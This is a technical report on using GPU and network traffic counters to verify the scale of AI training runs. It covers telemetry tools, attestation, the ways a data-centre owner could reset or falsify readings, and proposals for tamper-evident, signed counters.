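When switches do some of the adding, the amount each GPU sends changes. NCCL can do this on NVLink switches with a method called NVLS. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) measured NVLS at 479 GB per second and the ring at 398. In the simplest form of such a scheme, each GPU sends its block to the switch once and receives the sum, so the example's 1.75 GB falls to about 1 GB.

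Traffic within a server may bypass NVLink, which lowers the NVLink count. *FlexLink* (2025) speeds up exchanges within a server by moving typically 10 to 14 per cent of the data to PCIe and another 4 to 10 per cent to the NICs, which could take as much as 420 MB of the 1.75 GB off NVLink. Rerouting can also cause bytes to be counted twice. In *R2CC* (2025), a system that keeps jobs running when a NIC fails, a GPU may pass its data to a second GPU with a working NIC, and the same bytes then appear in both the NVLink and network totals.

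The amount of data each GPU sends hardly changes with cluster size. In a ring all-reduce of 1 GB, each GPU sends 1.75 GB in a cluster of 8 GPUs, 1.998 GB in one of 1,024 and just under 2 GB in one of 8,192. The total across all GPUs does grow, and *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026) gives the minimum as 2 × (p − 1) × n for p GPUs and n bytes. At least 2 × (q − 1) × n of that has to pass between servers if there are q servers. For the eight GPUs in two servers, this minimum is 2 GB, compared with the 3.5 GB that the simple ring sends between them. To estimate the number of GPUs from traffic, a verifier would therefore need totals from the whole cluster and the communication method, because accurate readings from a few GPUs are almost the same in a job of 1,000 GPUs as in one of 8,000.

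## What operators of deployed clusters learn from the counters

Supercomputing centres and cloud companies already read link counters on thousands of machines, mostly to find faults and to see how well jobs use the hardware. These operators wanted accurate readings for their own use, so their experience shows only what current software can collect from a willing owner, and a verifier may face an owner with a reason to misreport.

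### Collection across a whole cluster

Perlmutter, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory in California, has 1,792 servers with GPUs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) uses a month of its monitoring data. While a job runs, a program called LDMS collects readings from DCGM every 10 seconds, including the rates of data sent and received over NVLink and PCIe. Only administrators can change the interval.

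Storage is a minor problem at this rate. With four GPUs per server and eight bytes per value, the four link readings would take about 2 GB a day for the whole machine, not counting timestamps, so a year of them would fit on one ordinary disk. The flit samples from 10,000 Rubin GPUs would take about 5 TB a day, by the earlier estimate.

The study describes the NVLink readings as bytes per second, which supports the view that DCGM's profiling fields return rates. It also describes them as payload only, whereas NVIDIA's field list describes the readings as including headers. One of these descriptions is wrong unless they refer to different fields. Because hardware counters can be noisy, the study uses only counters that Perlmutter's staff have validated for operational monitoring.

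*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) sampled a cluster of A100 GPUs ten times a second, the fastest rate that DCGM offers. Each link reading was an average over 100 milliseconds, so the readings give the correct total traffic if the windows leave no gaps. Perlmutter's readings are 10 seconds apart, so if each one also covers only 100 milliseconds, 99 per cent of the time is unmeasured.

The researchers ran their monitoring for several months but analysed only the last 10 days, because only then did they have precise records of which job ran on which GPU. The counters contain no job names, so the researchers at Perlmutter also needed the scheduler's list of start times, end times and servers to match traffic to jobs. A verifier would need the same records, which come from the owner's software.

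The 10 days of clean data included only 343 samples of jobs on more than one GPU, and seven of jobs on more than one server. The study is therefore better evidence that fast collection works than of what large training jobs look like in the data.

Slower sampling can be adequate for other measurements. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) measured how busy a GPU's arithmetic units were during 3,000 seconds of matrix multiplication. Taking a reading every 30 seconds instead of every second left the 95 per cent confidence interval within 0.22 percentage points. But the tests used steady work, or work that changed every 10 seconds. Gradient traffic can start and stop in 9 milliseconds, so this result doesn't justify sampling NVLink rates every 30 seconds.

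### Missing and wrong readings

No operator seems to have published the share of link-counter readings that it loses. The closest figure comes from *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026), which uses monitoring data to predict GPU failures. The monitoring software was set to collect data every 60 seconds, but after the researchers filtered and aligned the data, the median interval between readings was 600 seconds. The filtering may account for part of the difference, so these figures don't show that the system lost nine readings out of ten. Still, the researchers call incomplete data "a first-order property of operational monitoring".

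A ten-minute gap between readings does little harm if the counter keeps a wide running total, because the next reading includes the traffic from the gap. If the counter reports rates, a reading that covers one minute would leave the other nine to be estimated, and a fully loaded 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 27,000 GB in that time.

The gaps may also be more common when a machine is failing. The same study's failure detector uses data about the monitoring system itself, as well as readings from the GPU and the operating system. That would make sense if failing machines tend to stop reporting properly. In that case, a verifier who filled each gap with the machine's average traffic would get a biased total, since a failing machine probably isn't doing its average amount of work.

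Some machines are missing from the data because nobody has set up their monitoring correctly. *EROICA* (2025), which describes a tool for finding slow spots in large training jobs, reports that NVLink had stopped working for three workers (the processes that carry out a job's computation), so all their traffic went over the slower PCIe connection. The ordinary monitoring missed the fault because its software was out of date on these machines, which were new to the cluster. The researchers noticed it only because the workers' exchanges took an abnormal amount of time. An NVLink meter on those machines would have correctly shown little or no traffic, even though a training run was under way.

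A counter can also fall behind the traffic. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces a slow connection at Alibaba Cloud to a NIC that updated its per-flow counters late. The control software treated an active flow as idle and removed its entry from the NIC. Slower software then had to process the packets, and the delay between two machines rose from 16 to 120 microseconds. These counters tracked individual flows, not port totals, but the case shows that a late count can make an active connection look idle in a working data centre.

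The same team found traffic that should have used RDMA but was travelling over TCP or UDP, the ordinary internet protocols. A meter that read only RDMA counters would have missed this traffic, but comparing those counters with the physical-port total would reveal it.

Operators can still learn a lot from imperfect readings, because a fault often shows up as a change. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how MegaScale, the company's earlier system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs, treats a plunge in RDMA traffic as a sign of a hidden error, whose cause engineers then have to find by hand. A count that is always 5 per cent too low is harmless for this purpose, so years of successful fault-finding are weak evidence of a counter's absolute accuracy.

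### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA now offers a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects readings from many owners' machines in one place. It consists of a cloud service that NVIDIA operates and an "in-band" agent, a small program that runs under each GPU server's own operating system. The service is free for NVIDIA's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data-centre GPUs, and NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

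NVIDIA describes the service as opt-in and customer-installed, and the agent as read-only, so it can't change a GPU's settings. According to NVIDIA's *Usage*, an administrator enrols a machine with an access key and can withdraw it with a single command, which deletes the stored credentials. The agent then sends nothing until someone enrols the machine again.

The link data come mainly from DCGM. NVIDIA lists bytes sent and received over NVLink and PCIe, as well as NVLink errors, retransmissions and recoveries. It lists no byte counts for InfiniBand or Ethernet, although the agent has components for both. Gradients sent to another server would therefore appear only in the PCIe figures, mixed with other PCIe traffic.

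The NVLink descriptions match DCGM's profiling fields, which are probably rates, so the service may not hold a running total. But it does collect data that would help a verifier notice a restart: the time of the machine's last boot, the driver version, and the GPU's energy use since the driver was last loaded. It also records GPU serial numbers and unique identifiers, which would help match the readings to an inventory.

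According to NVIDIA's *Configuration*, the agent by default sends data once a minute, retries a failed export up to three times, and keeps a local copy for 24 hours. The owner can set the interval anywhere from one second to 24 hours and turn off individual components, including the one for NVLink. An example in the document turns off the profiling component, which, judging by its name, supplies the NVLink byte readings.

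The example also shows how an honest owner could lose data by accident. It lengthens the export interval to two minutes but keeps a second setting that limits each export to the last minute of metrics. If these settings work as written, half the readings would stay on the machine, where the agent deletes them after a day. A long network failure could have a similar effect, since the first export after it would cover only one minute. A verifier could detect such gaps from the timestamps but would have to reach the local copy within 24 hours to fill them.

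### Which data Fleet Intelligence signs

The digital signatures that NVIDIA documents for Fleet Intelligence cover the integrity of the GPU, not its traffic readings. They are used for attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity, firmware or state with its own key. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration. The GPU signs these with a key tied to certificates on the device, and the agent passes them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values.

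NVIDIA's descriptions differ slightly on what signs the evidence. Its product page for NVIDIA GPU Health says that the agent "gathers and signs evidence using on-device certificates", while its fuller account of Fleet Intelligence says that the agent obtains measurements that are "digitally signed using on-device certificates". The second wording suggests that the GPU signs the measurements and the agent only requests and forwards them. NVIDIA's *Introduction* explains that the attestation service then issues its own signed token with the outcome.

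NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the kind of information in such a result: the driver version, the GPU firmware version, and whether the measurements match the reference. A pass helps a verifier by tying a known GPU to known firmware, but it doesn't authenticate the byte count that the agent reports a minute later.

The traffic readings have weaker protection. The agent must enrol over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, and it receives a token that it presents with later exports. The token shows that the sender holds valid credentials, but it is not a signature on each reading by the GPU that counted the traffic.

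Attestation also runs much less often than collection. By default it runs once every 24 hours, the shortest interval is five minutes, and the owner can turn it off. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support it, so a Hopper GPU can send traffic readings to the service without attestation.

### Training jobs in flow records

A cloud company faces part of a verifier's problem when customers rent its GPUs and keep the details of their training jobs private. It knows which machines each customer has rented, but not how many jobs run on them or how each job divides its work. Two research teams have tried to infer this from network traffic, each using different data.

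*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used flow records. A flow is a series of packets from one address to another, and each record gives its source, destination, start time, duration, size and the switches along its route. To produce the records, the switches copied the relevant parts of packets to a separate server. Port counters could not have supplied the same data because they contain no addresses.

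The method starts with every GPU in its own group. Whenever a record shows traffic between two GPUs, the program merges their groups, because GPUs in different training jobs don't need to exchange data. This usually leaves one job split across several groups, since some of its GPUs communicate only inside their servers, and the switches can't record that traffic. So the program also merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers.

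On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, one minute of records was enough to find 19 jobs, which the researchers confirmed with the internal teams that ran them. Under the second merging rule, the program would presumably count two jobs as one if they ran on the same servers and each used four of the eight GPUs in every server. A job that fits inside one server would not appear.

The program then works out how each job divides its work between servers. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of each update. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers and pass intermediate results in small pieces. Pipeline traffic between two GPUs comes in flows of one size, while a gradient exchange usually breaks into flows of several sizes. The program uses the longer pauses in traffic to separate updates, counts the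 different flow sizes in each update, and classifies the pair of GPUs by that count.

The method classified 96 per cent of GPU pairs correctly from one minute of data, averaged over five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent with the added rule that if GPU A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C belong to the same data-parallel group. Jiang and colleagues also reconstructed the timing of one 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3 per cent of the times recorded by profiling software on the machines.

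These results are impressive for an observer without access to the training software, though five jobs and one timeline are a small sample. All of them came from internal users, because the company could not see the true configuration of its customers' jobs. The observer also controlled the switches, and the users had no reason to disguise their traffic. An outside inspector would have neither advantage in a data centre whose owner also ran the jobs.

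### Parallelism from the rhythm of each NIC

The system that Liu and colleagues built at Alibaba Cloud comes closer to a test of port counters, because the only traffic data it needs is the throughput of each NIC, measured once a second. It has no records of which NIC sends to which, although Alibaba's allocation of NICs and GPUs shows which ones belong to each customer's task.

The method works because GPUs with the same role in different copies of a model send their data in the same rhythm. A short-time Fourier transform converts each NIC's throughput into frequencies that describe this rhythm, and the program groups NICs with similar results. It keeps the groups plausible by aiming for nearly equal sizes and never putting two NICs from the same server in one group.

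Their paper gives the example of a 512-GPU task with eight copies of the model, each on 64 GPUs. Ideally, the program finds 64 groups of eight NICs. The eight NICs per group imply eight copies, and therefore 512 ÷ 8 = 64 GPUs per copy. The groups don't all burst at the same moment, because data reaches the later layers of the pipeline after the earlier ones. Eight distinct delays indicate eight pipeline stages, which leaves 64 ÷ 8 = 8 GPUs to share the work of each layer.

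The method probably relies heavily on the rule about servers. The eight GPUs in a server share the same layers, so traffic through their NICs should rise and fall at nearly the same times, and throughput alone might put them all in one group. The method therefore needs an accurate record of which NIC is in which server, as well as the counts.

Sampling once a second showed the rhythm of the bursts but not their peak speed. In one example, the highest one-second averages were about 15 gigabits per second, although the researchers say the links briefly ran close to full speed. A 75-millisecond burst at full speed on a 200-gigabit link would produce that average. The average can still be used to calculate the volume sent during that second, about 1.9 GB.

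Alibaba has used the system in a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs to decide which connections to test for faults. For a task with 2,048 NICs, it cut the connections tested per round from about 60,400 to 2,600. Over six months, 98.2 per cent of its fault reports were correct, and it found 99.3 per cent of the known network failures. These percentages measure fault detection, so they support the inference about parallelism only indirectly. A badly wrong picture of the traffic should have left many faulty connections untested, but the team learned of missed failures only from users' complaints.

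The inference can fail when customers don't train in the usual way. Liu and colleagues mention customers who start a group of machines only to debug a model or a communication library, and new forms of parallelism that produce unfamiliar traffic. A wrong inference leads an operator looking for faults to run some unnecessary tests, but it could lead a verifier to miscount model copies.

### What port totals show without addresses

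Training repeats the same exchange at every update, so a port's traffic total should rise by nearly the same amount each time. Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues (*FlowPulse*, 2025) used this regularity to find faulty links in a simulated network of 32 leaf switches, which connect to the servers, and 16 spine switches, which connect the leaves. They could detect faults affecting as little as 1 per cent of a link's traffic.

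The simulation assumes a network that spreads each transfer evenly over all available spines. If a transfer contains d bytes and f of the s spines are unavailable to it because of failed links, then

data through each remaining spine = d ÷ (s − f)

When 16 working spines share 448 MB of gradients, each carries 28 MB. If one fails, the others carry 29.9 MB each, almost 7 per cent more, even though the training job hasn't changed. A verifier should therefore add up the traffic on all the spine ports of a leaf switch before concluding that the job has changed.

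Krebs and colleagues' design also marks the packets of one exchange and gives them priority, so that the switch can count them separately from other traffic. Ordinary port totals do not separate traffic in this way. They would be most informative on a port that serves one job at a time and is read often enough to distinguish one update from the next. The following table shows what a verifier could learn from network-port totals in that case, and where it would need other data.

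| Information | Port totals alone | Further data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Time between updates | yes, from the repeated bursts | none |
| Bytes sent per update | yes, if one job uses the port | packet marks or flow records on a shared port |
| GPUs that belong to one job | no | addresses, or the owner's scheduling records |
| Number of model copies | no | addresses, or a list of the job's NICs and servers |
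| Pairs of GPUs that exchange data | no | addresses; a list of NICs allows an inference |
| Exchanges inside a server | no | NVLink counters |

Operators also need to count NVLink traffic separately when switches help add up gradients, because this changes how much data each GPU sends. *NVLink Info*, from NVIDIA, lists separate packet and data counts for these operations in NVIDIA's UFM telemetry software. An operator could use these counts to tell whether a lower NVLink total reflects less training or a different way of adding up the same gradients.

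The hardest case for port totals is distinguishing one job of 1,024 GPUs from two jobs of 512 that train identical models for the same owner. Each GPU sends almost the same amount per update in both cases, in bursts of the same size. Timing may distinguish them. GPUs in one job wait for each other at every update, so a delay on one server holds up all 1,024, whereas two separate jobs would gradually drift out of step. Readings once a second might reveal that drift over several hours, but neither team tested this. Flow records would show the difference within a minute.

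## Who can reset or alter a reading before it is reported

A byte count passes through firmware, a driver, a library, a monitoring program and a stored file before an outsider sees it. The data centre owner's staff control most of these steps and may have a reason to misreport the count.

### From the chip to the stored file

An NVLink reading takes the following steps:

| Step | Who controls it | What they can do | What trace remains |
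|---|---|---|---|
| Register on the GPU | NVIDIA, through the chip's design | decide which bytes it counts | none for an outsider to read |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA, whose signature the chip requires | change how the GPU counts and reports | a new version number and hash |
| Driver | the server's administrator | reload, replace or modify it | the GPU's energy total restarts after a reload |
| NVML | the server's administrator | replace the library | none documented |
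| DCGM | the server's administrator | pause collection, choose fields, supply test values | a gap after a pause |
| Stored record | whoever holds the file or database | edit or delete it | any earlier copy in other hands |

Firmware is the low-level code that runs on small processors inside the GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that an owner can't easily replace it. A chip with Secure Boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, and rollback protection stops the owner from returning to an older version with a known weakness. However, an owner has physical access to the chips all year, and an attacker with that access can sometimes get past the signature check by disturbing the power supply.

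The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA at this step. The company has published the source code of its kernel driver modules, but most of the technology behind the GPU's security features is still closed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. An outsider can't inspect the firmware to see how it handles a byte count.

The driver, which runs inside the server's operating system, is the first place where the owner can alter a reading. Anyone with administrator rights can install a modified driver, and every later step depends on what it returns. NVML has withdrawn the function that reset NVLink traffic counters, but this protects only the register, not the copy of the number that the driver passes on.

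Once a reading leaves the NVML library, it can be edited like any other data. According to NVIDIA, its command-line tool nvidia-smi gets much of its information from NVML and can write it to CSV or XML files. These are plain text formats, so a changed digit looks the same as an original one. NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry* shows how a user chooses which DCGM fields an exporter publishes for other monitoring software. If the NVLink fields are not chosen, the published record lacks them, and a reader can't tell from the record whether the owner left them out or the GPU doesn't support them.

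Readings are much harder to falsify consistently if they go to an outside party soon after they are taken. If the owner hands over a month of readings in one file, the staff have had a month to make false figures agree with one another. Fleet Intelligence by default sends readings to an outside party every minute, so the staff would have to falsify each one before they knew what the rest of the month would look like. Prompt delivery protects against later editing, but not against a number that was already false when it left the server.

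### Test values in DCGM

DCGM has a documented function that replaces real readings with false ones, so that operators can test automatic alerts without overheating or damaging a GPU. NVIDIA's *Error Injection* describes how to supply a false reading and watch the response. In one example, the operator enters a count of 99,999 PCIe replays (repeated transmissions), and the health check returns advice to reconnect the card, even though the card has no fault.

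The function is off by default. An administrator has to enable it in the DCGM service's settings, and a program that only connects to the service can't do so. NVIDIA warns customers to use it only on isolated test machines because, once it is on, any program that can reach the service may change values that monitoring agents and other programs rely on. An older edition of NVIDIA's *Error Injection* gives a similar example without the enabling step, so the protection may depend on the DCGM version.

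In this guide, NVIDIA lists NVLink errors among the common uses of injecting test values. It doesn't specify whether users can also inject values into the traffic fields, and refers readers to another manual for the types of field that allow it. Even if the traffic fields don't accept test values, an administrator could still deceive a verifier by modifying the driver or the stored file.

The injection function shows that DCGM's output carries no proof of where a value came from. A health check treats an injected reading like a real one. The guide mentions a log warning when someone enters an invalid setting, but none when an injection succeeds. A verifier could ask the owner to report whether the function was on, but that report would come from the same machine.

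The setting that blocks injection doesn't prevent someone from pausing collection. Like any missed readings, a pause harms a record of rates far more than it harms a running total.

Test functions like this are common in monitoring software. AMD's *ECC Error Injection Testing* describes how to report false memory errors for a healthy GPU, to check that the software stops sending jobs to it. Neither company designed its monitoring tools to provide evidence against their user.

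### How the three technologies compare

InfiniBand totals are the easiest to clear, since Arch Linux's *perfquery* lists resetting as a normal option. But they can also take the shortest route to a verifier. A verifier's own computer on the network could query a switch for its totals without the reply passing through any GPU server's operating system.

The reply would still be unsigned and would cross a network that the owner manages. The advantage is also smaller for adapters than for switches. The kernel developers remarked that Intel's Omni-Path driver did not yet answer requests for the wide counters, which implies that software on the server helps produce the reply on some adapters.

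Current software offers no documented way to clear NVLink traffic totals, but every documented way to read them on a GPU goes through the owner's driver. An owner who wanted to report a lower figure could alter the reading in the driver, so they would have little reason to change the register itself.

Ethernet's discontinuity timestamp is the best record of a break in the count among the three link types. It helps detect a reset when a technician clears a port and forgets to report it. It is less useful against the owner, whose administrators also manage the switch software that keeps the timestamp.

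According to Petrie and Aarne, how far a verifier can trust such a measurement depends on whether the device makes it inside a boundary that protects against tampering, and on how many vulnerable or hard-to-audit components it passes through. All three technologies count inside a chip, which helps, but none has a documented way to carry the number out of the chip with proof that it is unchanged.

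### What a GPU signs

NVIDIA's GPUs and network adapters can already sign statements about themselves, a process called attestation. A question on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how this works for a GPU. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the GPU through the driver. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and a set of measurements, mostly hashes (short fingerprints of code or settings). The nonce prevents the owner from submitting an old report.

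The user who asked the question had loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its built-in firmware, its fuses (settings burned permanently into the chip) and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The "driver" in the measurements' name refers to the firmware that the driver loads.

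This is one user's experience on one system, but the reply explains the result. The result is a serious problem for a traffic meter because a GPU could pass attestation even when the software that fetches its NVLink totals is not NVIDIA's.

According to NVIDIA, the results of a check also show whether Secure Boot and the GPU's debugging functions are on, and whether anyone has revoked the GPU's certificate, all of which would help a verifier. The newest version can also list the GPU's physical connections to NVSwitches, which would help a verifier work out which counters belong to the same link. No version includes a count of bytes, packets or flits.

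A check can also fail when nobody has cheated. NVIDIA warned customers that some Hopper GPUs could fail the check because of a repair that permanently turns off a faulty memory channel. The repair changed the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognise the new values as legitimate.

### What a network device signs

NVIDIA's network devices follow a similar procedure. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters, BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. These devices use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF for checking the identity and state of hardware. NVIDIA (2025) lists eight supported SPDM commands. Most deal with certificates, versions and algorithms. One fetches the measurements, and none reads a performance counter.

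The full list of measurements for ConnectX-8 in NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* has 51 numbered entries, of which 31 are empty places reserved for later use. The other 20 hold:

- hashes of the firmware, the firmware settings and the hardware configuration
- version numbers, including security versions that help to expose outdated firmware
- identifiers for the type of device and for the individual adapter
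- the status of debug tokens, which are special permissions for support and testing.

A verifier can use the adapter's debug status to check whether a token is in use and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. Neither should be true if the status matches the reference value. However, a restart could clear the record of earlier use, so the verifier would need to check often enough that the owner could not restart the adapter unnoticed between checks.

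The ConnectX-8 list of signed measurements doesn't include a traffic total. SPDM doesn't appear to prevent one, because it allows measurements to be plain numbers as well as hashes, and the list already includes both. A rising byte count could not have a fixed reference value, but not every signed entry needs one. NVIDIA leaves several entries out of its reference file, including one for debug token configuration. Adding a signed total would require a new entry and new firmware, which only NVIDIA can supply.

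### Approved firmware and a true number

A firmware hash is the same whether a port has carried no data all day or 900 GB, so a successful hash check can't confirm a reading. Relying on that check is like inspecting the seal and serial number on an electricity meter, then letting the householder phone in the reading.

An administrator can clear an InfiniBand counter with the ordinary reset function, which approved firmware supports. The reset doesn't change the firmware's hashes, so the adapter still passes the next check.

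Attestation still narrows the ways to cheat. Without it, a verifier would have to consider altered firmware that counts only every second packet, or an old adapter that reports under a new one's identity. A successful check makes both much less likely, leaving the owner's software and the documented controls as the main concerns. However, Fleet Intelligence checks only once a day by default, so someone could make a change and reverse it in the almost 24 hours between checks.

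### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could protect more of a reading's route from the counter to the report. It runs a customer's work in a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the processor that the rest of the computer can't read or change. The GPU joins this protected area over an encrypted channel. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the aim as separating the roles of model owners, data owners and the companies that provide the machines. A customer can then rent a GPU without trusting the provider's staff.

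The processor can also attest to the software in the virtual machine. Intel's attestation service collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU separately and combines it in one result. If the virtual machine's approved image contained the driver, NVML and the monitoring agent, a verifier could check all three. The modified driver in the forum user's test should then fail the check.

Confidential computing protects the customer from the provider, but a verifier metering traffic needs protection from whoever is training the model. That may be the customer, who normally has administrator rights inside the virtual machine. A measurement taken when the machine starts doesn't cover what an administrator does later, so the approved image would also have to deny the customer access to the monitoring software.

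Petrie and Aarne describe further limits. As of April 2025, NVIDIA's version was an early release for single servers, and NVIDIA did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Researchers also sometimes find serious weaknesses in TEEs that can be exploited without physical access. An owner can always run a job outside the protected environment, in which case the meter inside it correctly reports very little traffic. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of protection may be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated actor with unrestricted access to the hardware.

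It is also unclear whether the NVLink counters remain readable in this mode. DCGM has a field that shows whether confidential computing is on, but the NVLink traffic entries in NVIDIA's field list don't specify what they return when it is on. NVIDIA might have good reason to restrict the counters, because traffic patterns reveal something about a customer's job, as the cloud studies in the previous section found. An inspector could test this by sending a known amount of data between two GPUs with the mode off and then on, and comparing the counts.

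### Comparing the two ends of a link

The strongest reply to these doubts is that nobody has to trust a single counter, because the totals at the two ends of a cable should agree. If the owner lowers only one total, the two will no longer match.

For one direction of a link, the comparison is

|ΔT − ΔR − L| ≤ e × ΔT + 2 × r × d

where

- ΔT is the increase in the sender's transmit total between two readings
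- ΔR is the increase in the receiver's receive total
- L is the data lost or rejected on the cable, which the verifier estimates from the error counters
- e is the relative difference that remains between two counters on a healthy link
- r is the speed of the link
- d is the longest delay between reading one end and reading the other.

The last term allows for a delay between reading the counters at the two ends. At 50 GB per second, a delay of 10 milliseconds can make the counts differ by 500 MB. The term includes a factor of two because this delay can occur at both the first and the last reading.

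Both totals must use the same unit and include the same parts of each packet. On Ethernet, a verifier may first have to adjust one total for the checksum, and on NVLink, the verifier must compare the raw total at one end with the raw total at the other. The value of e would have to come from tests on healthy links, since nobody seems to have published one.

Suppose those tests gave a counting difference of 0.01 per cent, and that a 400-gigabit link sends 90,000 GB in an hour, half of what it could carry. The two totals should then agree to within 10 GB, allowing 9 GB for counting differences and 1 GB for timing. If someone clears the sender's counter halfway through the hour, its record shows 45,000 GB while the receiver's shows 90,000, a gap too large for any plausible error to explain. An owner could hide about 22 of the example's roughly 200,000 updates, at 448 MB each, and stay within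 the tolerance.

Longer periods make the comparison more sensitive. The timing allowance stays at 1 GB however long the verifier waits, so at full speed it is 2 per cent of the traffic in one second but a negligible share over an hour. Comparing once a second would still help the verifier find when a mismatch began.

The same comparison catches honest mistakes. The readings would clearly disagree if a counter had saturated, a program had confused octets with units of four octets, or a NIC's wide counters always returned zero. They would also disagree if someone had moved a cable to a device outside the inventory, because the port at the listed address would no longer receive what the sender transmits.

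A verifier can extend the check across a switch, where the data entering through all the ports should equal the data leaving. However, the totals can differ even when every counter is correct, because a congested switch discards packets, and a switch that copies one GPU's data to seven others sends seven times what it received.

### When one owner controls both ends

The comparison tests only the difference between two numbers. If both reported totals are too low by the same amount x, that amount cancels:

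(ΔT − x) − (ΔR − x) = ΔT − ΔR

A link that carried 90,000 GB passes if both records show 50,000. The check would also pass if both showed zero.

Petrie and Aarne argue that several independent sources make a guarantee more robust, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. The counters at the two ends of a link are mostly independent when hardware fails, since a worn cable or a faulty chip rarely affects both in the same way. They are not independent if an administrator has access to both machines and can alter both counters identically. Inside a data centre, the same staff usually manage the servers and the switches.

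Comparing the readings from both ends of a link is least reliable for NVLink inside one server, because both GPUs' readings pass through the same driver, and a single piece of altered software could change them consistently. On InfiniBand, an owner could make the two ends agree on too low a figure without altering any software. One command can reset the counters across the whole network at nearly the same moment, so the two ends of each cable still match afterward. The verifier would notice only by comparing the new totals with earlier readings stored where the owner couldn't alter them.

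The comparison is still useful against a dishonest owner because it forces the owner to falsify a whole set of records instead of one. In a cluster with thousands of links, the false figures would have to agree at both ends of each cable, across each switch, and with the packet counts. They would also have to agree with the machines' power use, which, as Petrie and Aarne note, is difficult to falsify without physical modifications. If an inspector can choose a port without warning and read it on the spot, the false figures have to be in the live system as well as in the files. All this makes falsification harder and increases the number of people who would have to know about it. But a well-resourced state might accept these difficulties, and one program with access to all the records could automate much of the falsification.

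The check is much stronger when the two ends of a link belong to parties with different interests. A cloud provider's switch counts what a customer's servers send, and the customer can't reset that count. A telecommunications company's equipment could provide a similar count on a line between two data centres, which would be directly relevant to the concern that an owner might split one training run across several sites. Both examples require the other party to be independent, which is doubtful if the same state owns both the data centre and the telecommunications company. Neither covers traffic between GPUs in the same server, or between servers in a building where one company runs everything.

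## Proposals for tamper-evident traffic records

An owner who controls both ends of a link can falsify both traffic totals so that they match, so researchers have looked for records that the owner could not falsify without leaving a trace. The existing chips could sign their own counts, or a separate device on the cable could measure the traffic. The most ambitious option is to build new measuring hardware and seal it in with the chip.

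### Signing the existing counters

The smallest change would be to the firmware alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes a related proposal to adapt the performance counters already in NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. These counters cover NVLink and PCIe bandwidth as well as arithmetic and memory accesses. Extra logic would set a maximum for each count, depending on the owner's licence. The *Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook*, which proposes stricter export controls for less secure chips, lists metering as a way to detect policy violations without revealing sensitive data.

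Neither source describes signed and dated readings of link counters. The design below is an inference from these wider proposals.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes counters that can only go up. One would hold the number of certificates that a chip has issued about its work, so that the owner couldn't delete any unnoticed. The chip would report this number with a signature and a nonce, a one-time random number from the verifier. Another would rise with every clock cycle in which the device ran without approved firmware. Neither counts traffic, but a port could use the same methods.

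To take a reading, the verifier would send a nonce to the device. The firmware would collect the port's byte totals, the device's identity and the number of times the totals had restarted, and sign them together with the nonce. The verifier wouldn't have to trust the device's clock, because the device can't sign a nonce before receiving it. If the reply arrives within a second, the verifier knows the time of the signature to within a second.

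In the earlier example, a port read 900 GB in the morning and 950 GB in the evening, with a reset in between. If the signed number of restarts had risen from 7 to 8, the verifier would know not to trust the 50 GB difference. To recover the missing traffic, the firmware would also have to save the old total before each reset. A sudden power cut leaves no time for that, so it would have to save regularly. With one save per second, a power cut on a full 400-gigabit link would lose at most 50 GB in each direction and add one to the number of restarts.

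The restart count must be stored where nobody can set it back. Baker and colleagues suggest burning a tiny fuse on the chip at each restart. Each fuse burns only once, so fuses could count restarts but not bytes. They also suggest that the verifier could send the device a password at start-up, and the device would keep it only in working memory. A device that couldn't return the password a week later must have restarted.

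Ansari ranks adapting existing counters as the cheapest of three designs for on-chip metering, because the silicon already exists, but gives no price. Petrie and Aarne classify firmware and software changes as the fastest to deploy. Neither source estimates how long a signed link counter would take to develop.

The main weakness is that the signing key would be on a chip that was not designed to resist tampering by its owner. Ansari considers this the weakest of the three designs against an adversary because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces meant for debugging. Ordinary processors also have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing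 and related security features.

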